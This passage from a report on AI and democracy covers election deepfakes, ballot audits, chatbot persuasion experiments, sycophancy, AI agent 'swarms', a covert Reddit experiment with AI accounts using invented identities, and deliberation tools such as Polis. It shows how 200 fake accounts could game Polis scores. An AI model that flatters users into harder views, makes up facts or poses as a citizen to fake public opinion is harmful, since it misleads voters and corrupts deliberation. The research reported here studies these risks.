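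Even if the ads changed few votes, they may have affected trust. In a University of California San Diego survey cited by NHPR, 61 percent of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms. Republicans were more concerned (66 percent) than Democrats (58 percent), although Republicans had run most of the ads. People can doubt an election because they believe fakes influenced other voters, even if they never fell for one themselves.

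### Making a claim and checking it

Making a false claim takes much less work than checking it. Paul Carpenter, the magician Kramer paid to make the fake Biden recording, told NBC News that he made it in under twenty minutes for about a dollar. State and federal investigators then spent months on the case. Video has become cheaper too. According to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026), the campaign ad maker Fred Davis said a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate.

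To answer the invented recording in which a county clerk seems to announce that polling places will open late, her office has to learn that it exists, reach her, confirm with every polling place that the hours have not changed, and get a correction to the people who heard it. If this takes two employees an hour and a half, each fake takes three hours of staff time. Someone who makes one fake every two minutes can produce thirty in an hour, and answering them one by one would take ninety hours of staff time.

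The election office could correct thirty false opening times with a single notice giving the right one. Staff can ignore most fakes, because they reach hardly anyone and an early denial might only spread them. False claims are hardest to answer when they concern a candidate's private conduct, which no official record can settle, or when they appear too late for anyone to investigate before people vote.

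The same difficulty helps people who want to dismiss true claims. Once people know that a recording could be fake, someone caught by a real one can deny it more convincingly. In 2018 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a photograph of a crowd at Detroit's airport, although thousands of people had been there and news organisations had filmed them.

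Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such denials work in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a politician's real scandal or watched a video of it. Some then read a response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more. In another, the politician blamed political opponents and urged supporters to rally. Other participants read an apology or no response.

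Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did when participants had read about the scandal in text. Support also rose among people outside the politician's own party. When participants had seen the scandal on video, the denials made little or no difference. The denials did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

The video result is encouraging, but the experiments took place before realistic AI video was widely available. People may now be more willing to believe that a real video is fake. Repeating the experiments today would show whether video still gives this protection. Participants also judged a politician after a single denial, which journalists and opponents would challenge in a real campaign.

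### Preparing corrections and marking what is real

An election office can do most of its work on false claims before they appear. It can print one web address and one telephone number on every polling card, and tell voters that it announces any change of time or place only there. A voter who hears a fake announcement in the clerk's voice then knows where to check it. The office can also agree with local broadcasters and both parties on whom they will call to verify a rumour, and test those phone numbers in an exercise. Staff can do all this without working out whether AI made the recording, because they only have to establish that the polling places will open on time.

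Warning people in advance can also make them more confident in the count. John Carey and colleagues tested two approaches in the United States and Brazil. One explained how officials keep elections secure and warned people that they would hear false claims of fraud. The other corrected such claims with statements from people who might have been expected to support the claims, such as members of the losing side. Both increased confidence in elections. Surveys cannot show whether that confidence would last through weeks of accusations from a defeated candidate.

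Provenance marking attaches information to a picture or recording about where it came from. In the most common standard, Content Credentials, a camera or editing program adds a cryptographic signature, and anyone can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. AI companies can also hide a watermark in what their systems generate. But a screenshot does not keep the signature, and people who want to deceive can choose software that adds no watermark. A missing mark therefore does not show whether a picture or recording is real.

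Provenance marking is more useful for authentic material. If an election office signs all its videos, a broadcaster can verify a video in seconds and treat an unsigned announcement with suspicion. A news photographer's signed original can help rebut a politician who calls a real photograph fake. Both uses depend on journalists being willing to check and explain signatures, since few voters will examine a file themselves.

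### Three approaches in law

Brazil has some of the strictest rules on AI in election campaigns. In February 2024 its Superior Electoral Court banned campaigns from using deepfakes to help or harm a candidate, even with the permission of the person shown. Campaigns must label other AI-made content. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose the right to run or, if elected, lose the office. For the October 2026 general election, the court added a ban on new AI-made content showing candidates or other public figures, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. During that period, a correction is least likely to reach the people who saw a fake.

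The European Union relies more on disclosure. Its regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires ads to show who paid for them, which election they concern, and whether they were targeted at particular groups. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy ads in the three months before a vote. These rules address the hidden payments described in the Romanian files more directly than synthetic media. The EU's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that AI made them, with a lighter duty for obvious satire.

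Disclosure rules can have side effects. Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU in 2025, saying the new rules were unworkable. Their withdrawal removed some opportunities for deception, but also an affordable way for new parties to reach voters. A politician with a large following can still publish a video like Orbán's on his own page.

In the United States, 31 states had laws on election deepfakes by July 2026, Jenkins reports. Most require disclosure in some circumstances, and they often let a candidate targeted by an unlabelled fake go to court. Michigan and Oregon exempt satire and parody. Texas has no general requirement to disclose AI in political ads, because a bill to introduce one failed in 2025 (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

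Different jurisdictions can therefore treat the same ad very differently. The Trojan horse ad would be illegal under the wording of Brazil's rules because it uses synthetic video of real people to harm a candidate. In the EU, its makers would have to disclose the use of AI in an unobtrusive way. In Michigan, they could argue that it was a parody and needed no label.

American courts have been sceptical of the stricter state laws. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California ban on deceptive election deepfakes, finding that it restricted too much protected speech. The man who challenged it had made a parody of a Kamala Harris ad. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters ruled for a political action committee that Montana had accused of breaking its deepfake law. She found that the law discriminated between viewpoints, Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates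 First Amendment*. Her ruling is preliminary and protects only those who sued.

The judges' concern is reasonable. Politicians have always exaggerated and mocked each other, and a government that can ban deceptive ads can use that power against its opponents. Brazil gives this decision to an electoral court rather than to elected politicians, but Bolsonaro's supporters already count the court's power over political speech among their main complaints. Strong enforcement could prevent some deception while making it harder for the losers to accept the result.

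Labels interfere less with speech, but the evidence for them is not very strong. Most of the AI-made ads in the midterms had none. Campaigns also have a reason to avoid them. In a 2024 experiment by researchers at New York University, a label made people think less of the candidate who ran the ad. A labeling rule could therefore penalize a campaign that followed it and used AI harmlessly, but not one that ignored it.

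Laws against lying about voting procedure have a better chance of surviving in court. The US Supreme Court said in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedure. A judge can check a claim about an election date against the public record, without having to decide whether an insult is fair. These laws should apply however the message was made, and they should clearly cover party primaries, which might have avoided part of the argument at Kramer's trial.

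### Checking the count against paper

Paper ballots give officials a record of the vote that does not depend on software. If the machines make a mistake, or someone tampers with them, people can count the paper. Losing candidates can also watch the count, which is more persuasive than an assurance that the software is secure.

Counting every ballot again by hand is slow, so some American states use risk-limiting audits, in which officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never becomes strong enough, they count all the ballots by hand, and that count decides the winner. Colorado carried out the first regular statewide audits of this kind in 2017.

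The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner. With a limit of 10 percent, the audit has at least a 90 percent chance of leading to a full hand count if the machines have named the wrong winner. This is different from the chance that a winner who passes the audit is the right one, which is usually much higher than 90 percent because wrong results are rare to begin with.

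In the most efficient version, the machines keep a record of how they read each ballot, and officials compare that record with the paper. Mark Lindeman and Philip Stark give a rule for deciding when to stop in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (2012). For a risk limit of 10 percent, leaving out a small credit for errors that hurt the winner, the number of ballots to check is approximately:

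n = (4.8 + 1.4a + 7b) / m

Here m is the winner's lead as a share of all ballots cast, and a is the number of sampled ballots on which the machine overstated the lead by one vote, for example by reading a blank ballot as a vote for the winner. Similarly, b is the number on which it overstated the lead by two votes, by reading a vote for the loser as one for the winner.

Suppose 200,000 people vote, and the machines report 105,000 votes for one candidate and 95,000 for the other. The lead is 10,000 votes, or 5 percent, so m is 0.05. If officials find no errors, they can stop after checking 4.8 / 0.05 = 96 ballots. If they find one blank ballot that the machine read as a vote for the winner, they need to check 6.2 / 0.05 = 124. If they find one vote for the loser that the machine gave to the winner, they need to check 236.

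A random sample of 96 ballots out of 200,000 can be enough. To turn a tie into a 10,000-vote lead, the machines would have had to switch at least 5,000 votes, or one ballot in forty. The chance that 96 randomly chosen ballots would include none of those is 0.975 to the power of 96, or about 9 percent, which is below the 10 percent limit. The same sample size would be enough for an election with ten million ballots and the same percentage lead, because the chance depends on the share of ballots switched.

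If the machines keep no record of individual ballots, officials can only check whether the winner is ahead in a sample of the paper ballots. This requires a much larger sample, about 1,900 ballots on average for a 5 percent lead. With a lead of half a percent, the comparison method needs 960 ballots, while the method without machine records needs about 184,000 on average, so officials may as well count every ballot.

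### What an audit cannot repair

An audit checks only whether officials counted the paper ballots correctly. If someone has removed, added or altered ballots, the audit will confirm the wrong result. Officials therefore need to seal the ballot containers, record who has handled them, and check that the number of ballots matches the number of people who voted. Where voters choose on a screen that prints the ballot, the paper is reliable only if they check it before handing it in.

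An audit of paper ballots cannot find voters whom officials wrongly removed from the rolls, or who stayed home because of a fake call, because they left no ballot to sample. Officials therefore have to check the rolls before the election and correct false claims while people can still vote.

Brazil's voting machines do not print a paper ballot for each voter, so officials there cannot carry out this kind of audit. The electoral court publishes the totals from each machine and tests a sample of machines on election day, which offers considerable protection. But a voter who distrusts the software has no independent record of individual votes. In 2021 the lower house of Congress rejected a proposal for printed votes that Bolsonaro had championed. Opponents feared that losing candidates would use the printed votes to challenge sound results. They might well have done so, but Bolsonaro's party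 challenged the 2022 result even without printed votes.

Paper ballots do not ensure that losers accept the result. Georgia's 2020 presidential race was so close that the state audited it by counting all of its roughly five million ballots by hand. The count confirmed that Biden had won, but Trump continued to deny it. Most of Trump's voters had not seen the count themselves, and they heard about it from people they trusted or distrusted for other reasons.

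Officials can make the result easier to accept by involving the losing side early. In Colorado, officials roll ten-sided dice in public to generate the random number that determines which ballots are audited. If each party sends someone to roll a die, and its observers then read the chosen ballots aloud, a defeated candidate who disputes the audit has to contradict his own observers. He may still do so, but some of his supporters will have heard a different account from people on their own side.

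## Keeping public deliberation independent of the systems that inform it

An accurate vote count doesn't show how people formed their opinions. Newspapers, parties and pressure groups have always tried to influence those opinions, mostly in public. If a newspaper printed a false claim about a nitrate rule, the agency responsible, a farmers' union or a rival paper could answer it. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and usually nobody else sees what the chatbot tells them.

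Researchers worry that AI could harm public deliberation in four ways. Chatbots could persuade large numbers of people one by one. People who get help from the same few models could end up with the same few ideas. A chatbot that agrees with its user could make that user's views harder to change. And AI agents could pose as citizens and give a false picture of what the public thinks. Large experiments have measured persuasion, but the danger from AI agents is still mostly conjecture.

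### How well chatbots persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied nearly 77,000 British adults. Some talked for about nine minutes with a language model instructed to argue for a position on a political issue, while a control group did not. Everyone rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the average version of the conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

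The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive. Asking a model to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked better than asking it to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Further training aimed at persuasion also helped, making a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

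Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one. They also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. The result from Hackenburg and colleagues is more convincing because their British sample was much larger, though the two studies also used different tasks and were run in different countries.

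An experiment published in 2025 by Francesco Salvi and colleagues seems to show that personal details matter much more. In it, 900 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4 online. Some opponents received details such as the participant's age, education and party. When GPT-4 had these details, participants' odds of moving towards its position were 81 percent higher than with a human opponent. If a human opponent had a 50 percent chance of success, GPT-4 would have a chance of about 64 percent.

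The 81 percent is the gain over human debaters when GPT-4 had personal details, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe it as the gain over arguments that were not personalised. The figure therefore also includes any advantage GPT-4 had without those details. That advantage was too small for the experiment to confirm. Salvi and colleagues measured opinions only right after the debate, so their experiment did not test whether the effect lasted.

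Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during election campaigns. Before the 2024 US presidential election, they asked 2,306 Americans about their preferences and randomly assigned each a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Science in Poland, the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, and the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that the findings contradict the common view that political opinions are extremely hard to change.

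The effects were larger in Canada and Poland in 2025, where opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points. Rand said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in ten respondents there changed their stated vote. According to a referee's report in the published *Peer Review File*, about a third of the initial effect lasted more than a month.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

These experiments did not show whether skilled people could do as well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader, including randomly recruited members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of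 up to £1,000. The control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

The debaters moved people 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching produced no statistically clear improvement.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It sent messages of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12.

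The result may not apply to every kind of persuasion. Participants and persuaders were strangers who communicated only by text, and a neighbour talking at the door may be more persuasive than a champion debater typing to a stranger. The website also blocked pasting for everyone, so human persuaders could not use prepared answers the way a campaign worker normally could.

Another experiment tested behaviour rather than opinions. The researchers gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while talking to AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

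In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again. The effect of AI on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

| Experiment | Participants | Compared with | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 76,977 in the UK | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
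| Salvi and colleagues (2025) | 900 in the US | Human opponents | 81% higher odds of moving towards a GPT-4 that had personal details | Not measured |
| Lin and colleagues (2025), US | 2,306 | Chatbots for the rival candidate | 2.3 to 3.9 points among opponents | About a third left after a month |
| Lin and colleagues (2025), Canada and Poland | About 1,500 and 2,100 | Chatbots for the rival candidate | Up to 10 points among opponents | A smaller effect after a month or more |
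| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), opinions | 4,055 in the UK | Non-political chat | 12.9 points among those contacted again | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), donations | 2,888 in the UK | Professional canvassers | 14.7 pence more per £1 | No detectable difference after 4.5 months |

### What happened to accuracy

In the 2025 British experiments, 81 percent of the models' checkable claims were mostly accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make inaccurate claims about 30 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent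 on average.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. In one version of the experiment, a model told to make up facts made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. More likely, a model asked for many facts runs out of accurate ones and starts making false claims.

Although a campaign therefore gains little by lying, it may not suffer much if it fails to check its claims. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), participants could barely tell when their conversation partner was getting facts wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the partner had made things up, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. The people who build and deploy the chatbots have to catch these errors if users can't.

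Chatbots may also be less accurate when they argue for one side. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied. The researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. In a commentary on the experiments, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that the models contain more information supporting one side than the other. A voter who relied on such a chatbot for the conservative case would then get a worse version of it than a good conservative newspaper would print.

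### Why the effects may be modest

All of these experiments paid people for their attention. Outside a study, most people would not spend a quarter of an hour discussing immigration with a campaign's chatbot, and those who did would probably already have firm opinions. If a campaign persuaded 5 percent of voters to have such a conversation, and each of those voters' opinions moved by 12.9 points, the average opinion of the electorate would move by about 0.65 points. If 1.9 points of their shift remained after several months, the electorate's average shift would be about 0.1 points.

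In 2025, Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues estimated that a campaign would spend between $48 and $74 to persuade one voter with a chatbot, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with about $100 by conventional methods. This saving would not transform campaigning, because getting someone to start the conversation costs far more than the AI's replies.

Rival persuaders can also offset each other. Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved some people towards Trump and others towards Harris, so if both campaigns had used them to reach equal numbers of voters, much of the effect would have cancelled out. But the sides in a political dispute often have unequal resources. For example, a manufacturer facing a costly rule can usually outspend the people the rule would protect. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI developers could also favour one side by deciding which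 positions their models will argue for.

The effects of persuasion fade, which is reassuring for a debate that lasts years but much less so for an election, because a campaign can talk to people in the last week before the vote. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations keep the effects from fading.

So far, the evidence suggests that chatbots are a somewhat better campaign tool rather than a means of controlling public opinion. The risk would grow if people came to rely on one assistant for most of their political information, because it would already have the attention that campaigns otherwise have to pay for. Chatbots' ability to persuade can also benefit the public. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people talked with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted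 at least two months.

Campaign chatbots are harder for opponents to answer than television ads, because opponents can watch an ad but can't see a chatbot's private conversations with voters. Election regulators could require campaigns to disclose who is paying for a chatbot and to publish the instructions it is given. Journalists could also talk to the chatbot through test accounts and report what it says. These measures would let opponents contest the chatbot's arguments without anyone publishing voters' conversations.

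### Many people drawing on the same few models

Chatbots can influence debate even when nobody has told them to persuade. In experiments, people who write with the same model tend to write more similar things. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He asked a few dozen writers to produce short argumentative essays, some alone and some with a language model that suggested text. Essays by different people became more alike when the model had been further trained to follow instructions, but not when they used a version without that training. The text that people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the similarity came mainly from the model's contributions.

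Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a similar pattern in fiction. They asked about 300 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better and more creative, so each writer had a reason to accept the help. But those stories also resembled each other more.

Suggested text can also affect what people think. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that favoured one side were more likely to argue for that side, and in a survey afterwards, their own opinions had moved towards it.

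Experiments have found that AI narrows the range of what people write, but the claim that public debate as a whole is narrowing remains conjecture. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that this broader narrowing would be hard to notice, because no one compares the framings that chatbots offer in millions of private conversations. They also acknowledge that some standardization is useful, since people need common terms to understand each other. Long before AI, newspapers made debate more uniform by printing the same agency reports.

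A public agency could use comments it already has on file to check whether the range of arguments is narrowing. It could randomly sample 200 comments from 2021 and 200 from 2026 on similar rules, and have readers count the different arguments in each sample. If the number fell from 40 to 25 while the comments became longer and better written, AI assistance would be one plausible cause. The agency could also ask people for facts and experiences before offering them help with writing, since people's own contributions seem to stay varied.

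### Private agreement

Language models often tell people what they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Developers train the models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

Steve Rathje and colleagues tested how agreeable chatbots affect political views in three experiments with about 3,300 participants. People became more extreme and more certain after talking briefly with a chatbot that agreed with them, and less so after talking with one that challenged them. They preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it less biased. The increase in extremity and certainty came mainly from the one-sided facts the chatbot supplied, while its flattery mostly made the conversation more pleasant. A polite assistant that also mentioned the other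 side's best evidence might therefore do little harm.

These experiments show hardening after one short conversation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear a longer process, in which an assistant remembers what its user believes and gives increasingly accommodating answers over months or years. No experiment has yet followed people for that long, so this part of their argument is conjecture. It also depends on people using assistants instead of sources that would have challenged them.

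Research has found that early fears of social media and search engines enclosing users in "filter bubbles" of agreeable news were overstated, which is a reason for caution about similar fears over chatbots. Unlike a news feed, however, a chatbot can answer a person's particular doubts. That could make it better at reinforcing a belief, but Costello and colleagues' experiment suggests that it can also make it better at correcting one. The effect depends largely on whether developers reward models for being accurate or for keeping users happy.

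### AI agents that pose as citizens

Older networks of fake accounts were fairly easy to find because they posted the same text at the same time. In 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned in *Science* of "swarms" of AI agents. Each agent would have its own personality and memory, write in its own style and adjust to how people responded, while pursuing a shared goal. The swarms might never need to persuade anyone directly, because people judge what is normal or popular partly by what others seem to say. A few thousand fake accounts could make a rare opinion look common.

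This is mostly a forecast, although researchers have tested parts of it. Between late 2024 and early 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and some claimed invented identities, such as a trauma counsellor. Users learned of the experiment only when the researchers disclosed it. After an outcry over the lack of consent, the researchers did not publish their results, so their claim that the comments were unusually persuasive never went through peer review.

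The Reddit accounts show that AI can pass for a person in a political discussion. They do not show that thousands of agents can coordinate for months without detection, or that doing so would change public opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues note reports of real covert campaigns using AI to hold text conversations with members of the public, but there is little published evidence about their effect. Failed campaigns are easier to find than successful ones, so observation alone may underestimate the risk.

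The direct defence against fake accounts is to verify that each account belongs to a person, but this has the same drawbacks as identity checks on public comments. Officials and journalists can reduce the damage more easily by measuring public opinion through random surveys instead of online discussion, because fake accounts cannot be used to opt into a random survey.

### The Habermas Machine

Some researchers want to use AI to improve deliberation. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment with a system that helps small groups find statements they can agree on. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that decisions are legitimate when they come from free and reasoned discussion.

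Suppose five residents disagree about how quickly to lower the nitrate limit. The system would take them through these steps:

1. Each resident privately writes an opinion.
2. A language model reads all five opinions and drafts several possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts, from each resident's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines the five predicted rankings and selects the draft that does best in comparisons with each of the others.
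4. The residents read the leading draft and write criticisms. One might object that it ignores the cost to small waterworks.
5. The language model uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the system ranks and selects again.
6. The residents choose between the statements themselves.

More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments, which covered questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Participants preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator 56 percent of the time, and they rated the AI's statements as clearer and fairer. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the process. The statements gave weight to minority criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's view. An online assembly whose members resembled the British population produced similar results.

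The margin over human mediators is small, and the mediators were ordinary participants rather than trained professionals. The system does not check facts, so a group could agree on a statement that rests on a false figure. The people in the experiment also had no power to lose. A farmers' union that expects the new limit to hurt its members has a reason to withhold agreement that a paid volunteer does not have. The experiment is good evidence that AI can draft fair compromises for small groups, but it provides much less evidence that those compromises would hold in a real political conflict.

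### Mapping opinion with Polis

Polis is an open-source website for large groups. Participants write short statements, and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement, which prevents arguments between individuals from taking over. The basic method predates modern language models and does not need them.

The software treats each person's votes as a row of numbers. It finds the two directions in which votes differ most and uses them to place each person on a map, where people who vote alike appear close together. It then divides the people on the map into groups. To find statements that unite the groups, it scores each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it, with a small adjustment for statements with few votes.

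Suppose 1,000 people discuss the nitrate rule, and the software finds a group of 800, mostly parents, and a group of 200, mostly farmers.

| Statement | Parents who agree | Farmers who agree | All who agree | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the limit next year | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| Give small suppliers more time | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.53 |

Polis ranks the extra time above the immediate limit, even though the limit has more total support, because both groups support the extra time. Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to consult people about regulating Uber. Uber's supporters and opponents disagreed about a great deal, but Polis identified rules on matters such as safety and insurance that both sides accepted.

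Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think such systems resist floods of AI-written comments far better than an open inbox does. In the example, 10,000 fake parents could not raise the score of the immediate limit much, because the farmers' 10 percent support would still hold it down. But a careful attacker could create 200 accounts that voted like farmers on everything else and supported the immediate limit. Support in the farmers' group would then rise to 55 percent and the statement's score to about 0.50. The researchers therefore say that Polis, too, needs a way to verify that participants are people.

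Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, raises a different objection, that most platforms of this kind offer "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools". Participants vote on very short statements and don't have to give reasons or respond to anyone else's. Polis can show an agency where a compromise might lie, but it cannot make the farmers and the parents explain their views to each other.

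### Assemblies chosen by lottery

A citizens' assembly gives people time to explain themselves. Organisers choose its members by lottery, or sortition. They usually send invitations to thousands of random addresses, then draw the members from those who accept, so that the assembly resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. The members, typically 50 to 200 people, spend several weekends hearing witnesses and discussing the question in small groups before they vote on recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country liberalise its abortion law, and voters approved the necessary constitutional change the following year.

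Sortition protects an assembly against impersonation because nobody can put themselves forward. Suppose organisers send 20,000 letters to five million addresses, so each address has a 0.4 percent chance of receiving one. Someone who inserted 1,000 false addresses could expect about four letters. They would still have to get through the second draw and send a real person to the meetings, whereas the same effort would be enough to flood an open forum.

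Assemblies are still open to other kinds of influence. Most people decline the invitation, so the members may be unusually interested in politics. The organisers choose the witnesses. Members can also ask a chatbot at home about what they have heard, and if most use the same one, its errors could affect the whole group. Organisers could ask members to bring the chatbot's answers to the next session, where witnesses and other members can challenge them.

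Using AI to run the discussion could also change who takes part. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed a representative sample of 1,850 Germans about taking part in a deliberation. People were less willing to join, and expected a worse discussion, if AI would help to run it. The effect was weaker among those who already liked AI. The event was hypothetical, and people may change their minds once they have tried one. But an assembly moderated by AI might attract too many AI enthusiasts, which would be a particular problem if the subject were AI.

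### How far AI should go

In *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?* (2024), the philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali argue that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. They object to using AI to combine citizens' opinions or to predict how people would vote on questions they haven't been asked. In their view, taking part has value beyond the quality of the result, and people who disagree deeply need a procedure that is fair and open to inspection. They would still welcome AI in informal public life, where it can help people find information and hold leaders to account.

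*Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) proposes using AI to support deliberation among tens of thousands of people. The AI would summarise and group participants' contributions, moderate abusive language, and prompt people to reflect before they post. A human facilitator can attend to only a few people at a time, while adding one more participant to an AI-supported discussion costs little. *Position* estimates that the cost of running a model at a given quality has been falling roughly tenfold a year.

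Enríquez and colleagues cite Lazar and Manuali with approval and agree that AI should not make decisions for citizens. They differ from Lazar and Manuali mainly on summarising, which they treat as support for human discussion. But an official who receives 15,000 responses may read only the summary. Whatever the summary leaves out then has no effect on the decision, so Lazar and Manuali's worry is reasonable even when a person formally decides.

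*Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026, Carnegie Endowment) gives the example of a transport plan that receives 10,000 comments, 200 of which describe its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI summary may put those 200 under "community impact" or drop them. Weinberg thinks AI can be very useful for analysing public comments, and reports that it helped Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long responses about land use. But he finds that most public bodies lack the staff to evaluate such software, often fail to use their right to audit it, and have no accepted standard to hold suppliers to.

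He proposes that independent testers check whether AI preserves rare and dissenting views about as well as human readers, and that governments refuse to use any system that fails. An agency could run this test with the planted letters described earlier for the nitrate rule. It could also show each participant how the software classified her comment and let her correct it. Until an agency can do both, it would be safer to use AI to help staff find comments than to let an AI summary replace those comments.

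### Ballot initiatives

In some countries and American states, citizens can propose a law and put it to a public vote if they collect enough signatures. David Altman, a political scientist who has long studied direct democracy, sees these initiatives as a "safety valve" for demands that parliaments ignore. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), he warns that AI could make them much cheaper and more frequent. He fears that AI will draft the laws, find likely signers and tailor messages to each voter so quickly that there is no time for public discussion.

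In a hypothetical case set in 2029, a secretly funded AI system identifies public anger about immigration, drafts an initiative for mass deportations, gathers the signatures within days and fills online forums with fake supporters. The measure passes with 58 percent of the vote.

The scenario is conjectural, and Altman's real examples give it limited support. He says the Brexit referendum of 2016 and Chile's constitutional vote of September 2022 had similar dynamics, but both took place before generative AI was in wide use. Drafting has also rarely been the main obstacle to launching an initiative. Swiss campaigners, for instance, must collect 100,000 signatures from registered voters within 18 months to propose a constitutional amendment. AI can help find those voters but cannot legally sign for them. An election office that checks signatures properly would stop an initiative that had only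 artificial support.

There is more reason to worry about the campaign after an initiative qualifies. Voters often know little about a ballot measure and have no party label to guide them, so a chatbot's arguments may sway them more than in a presidential race. Lin and colleagues found large effects when chatbots discussed a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Where voters know little, an accurate chatbot could also help them a good deal.

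Altman proposes watermarks for AI-generated material, publicly run AI services and independent audits of the software that campaigns use. A watermark would do little against text that someone has reworded. Oregon has tried an approach that does not depend on identifying AI. In several elections since 2010, about two dozen voters chosen by lottery have spent several days questioning both sides of a ballot measure. They then wrote a page of findings, which the state printed in the pamphlet it sends to every voter. Researchers found that people who read the page knew more about the measure. Each panel costs money, so if AI did multiply the number of initiatives, a state would have to pay for more panels or require more signatures to put a proposal on the ballot.

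## Keeping automated government decisions open to challenge

Besides setting rules for everyone, governments decide individual cases, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, owes tax or may stay in the country. Automated decision systems, software that makes or largely determines official decisions, now handle many of these cases. When a system makes a mistake, the person affected needs a way to get it corrected, and officials need to learn of it before the system repeats it thousands of times.

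### What a challenge requires

Suppose a benefits office tells a woman it has overpaid her by A$3,000 and wants the money back. To challenge this, she needs to know the rule, such as how much she may earn in a fortnight before her benefit falls. She also needs a record of the facts the office used, so she can check that it has her earnings right. The office has to give reasons that she or an adviser can test, which here means showing its calculation. A reviewer needs the authority to change the result. Finally, someone has to answer for the decision, in Bovens's sense of explaining it to a forum that may impose consequences.

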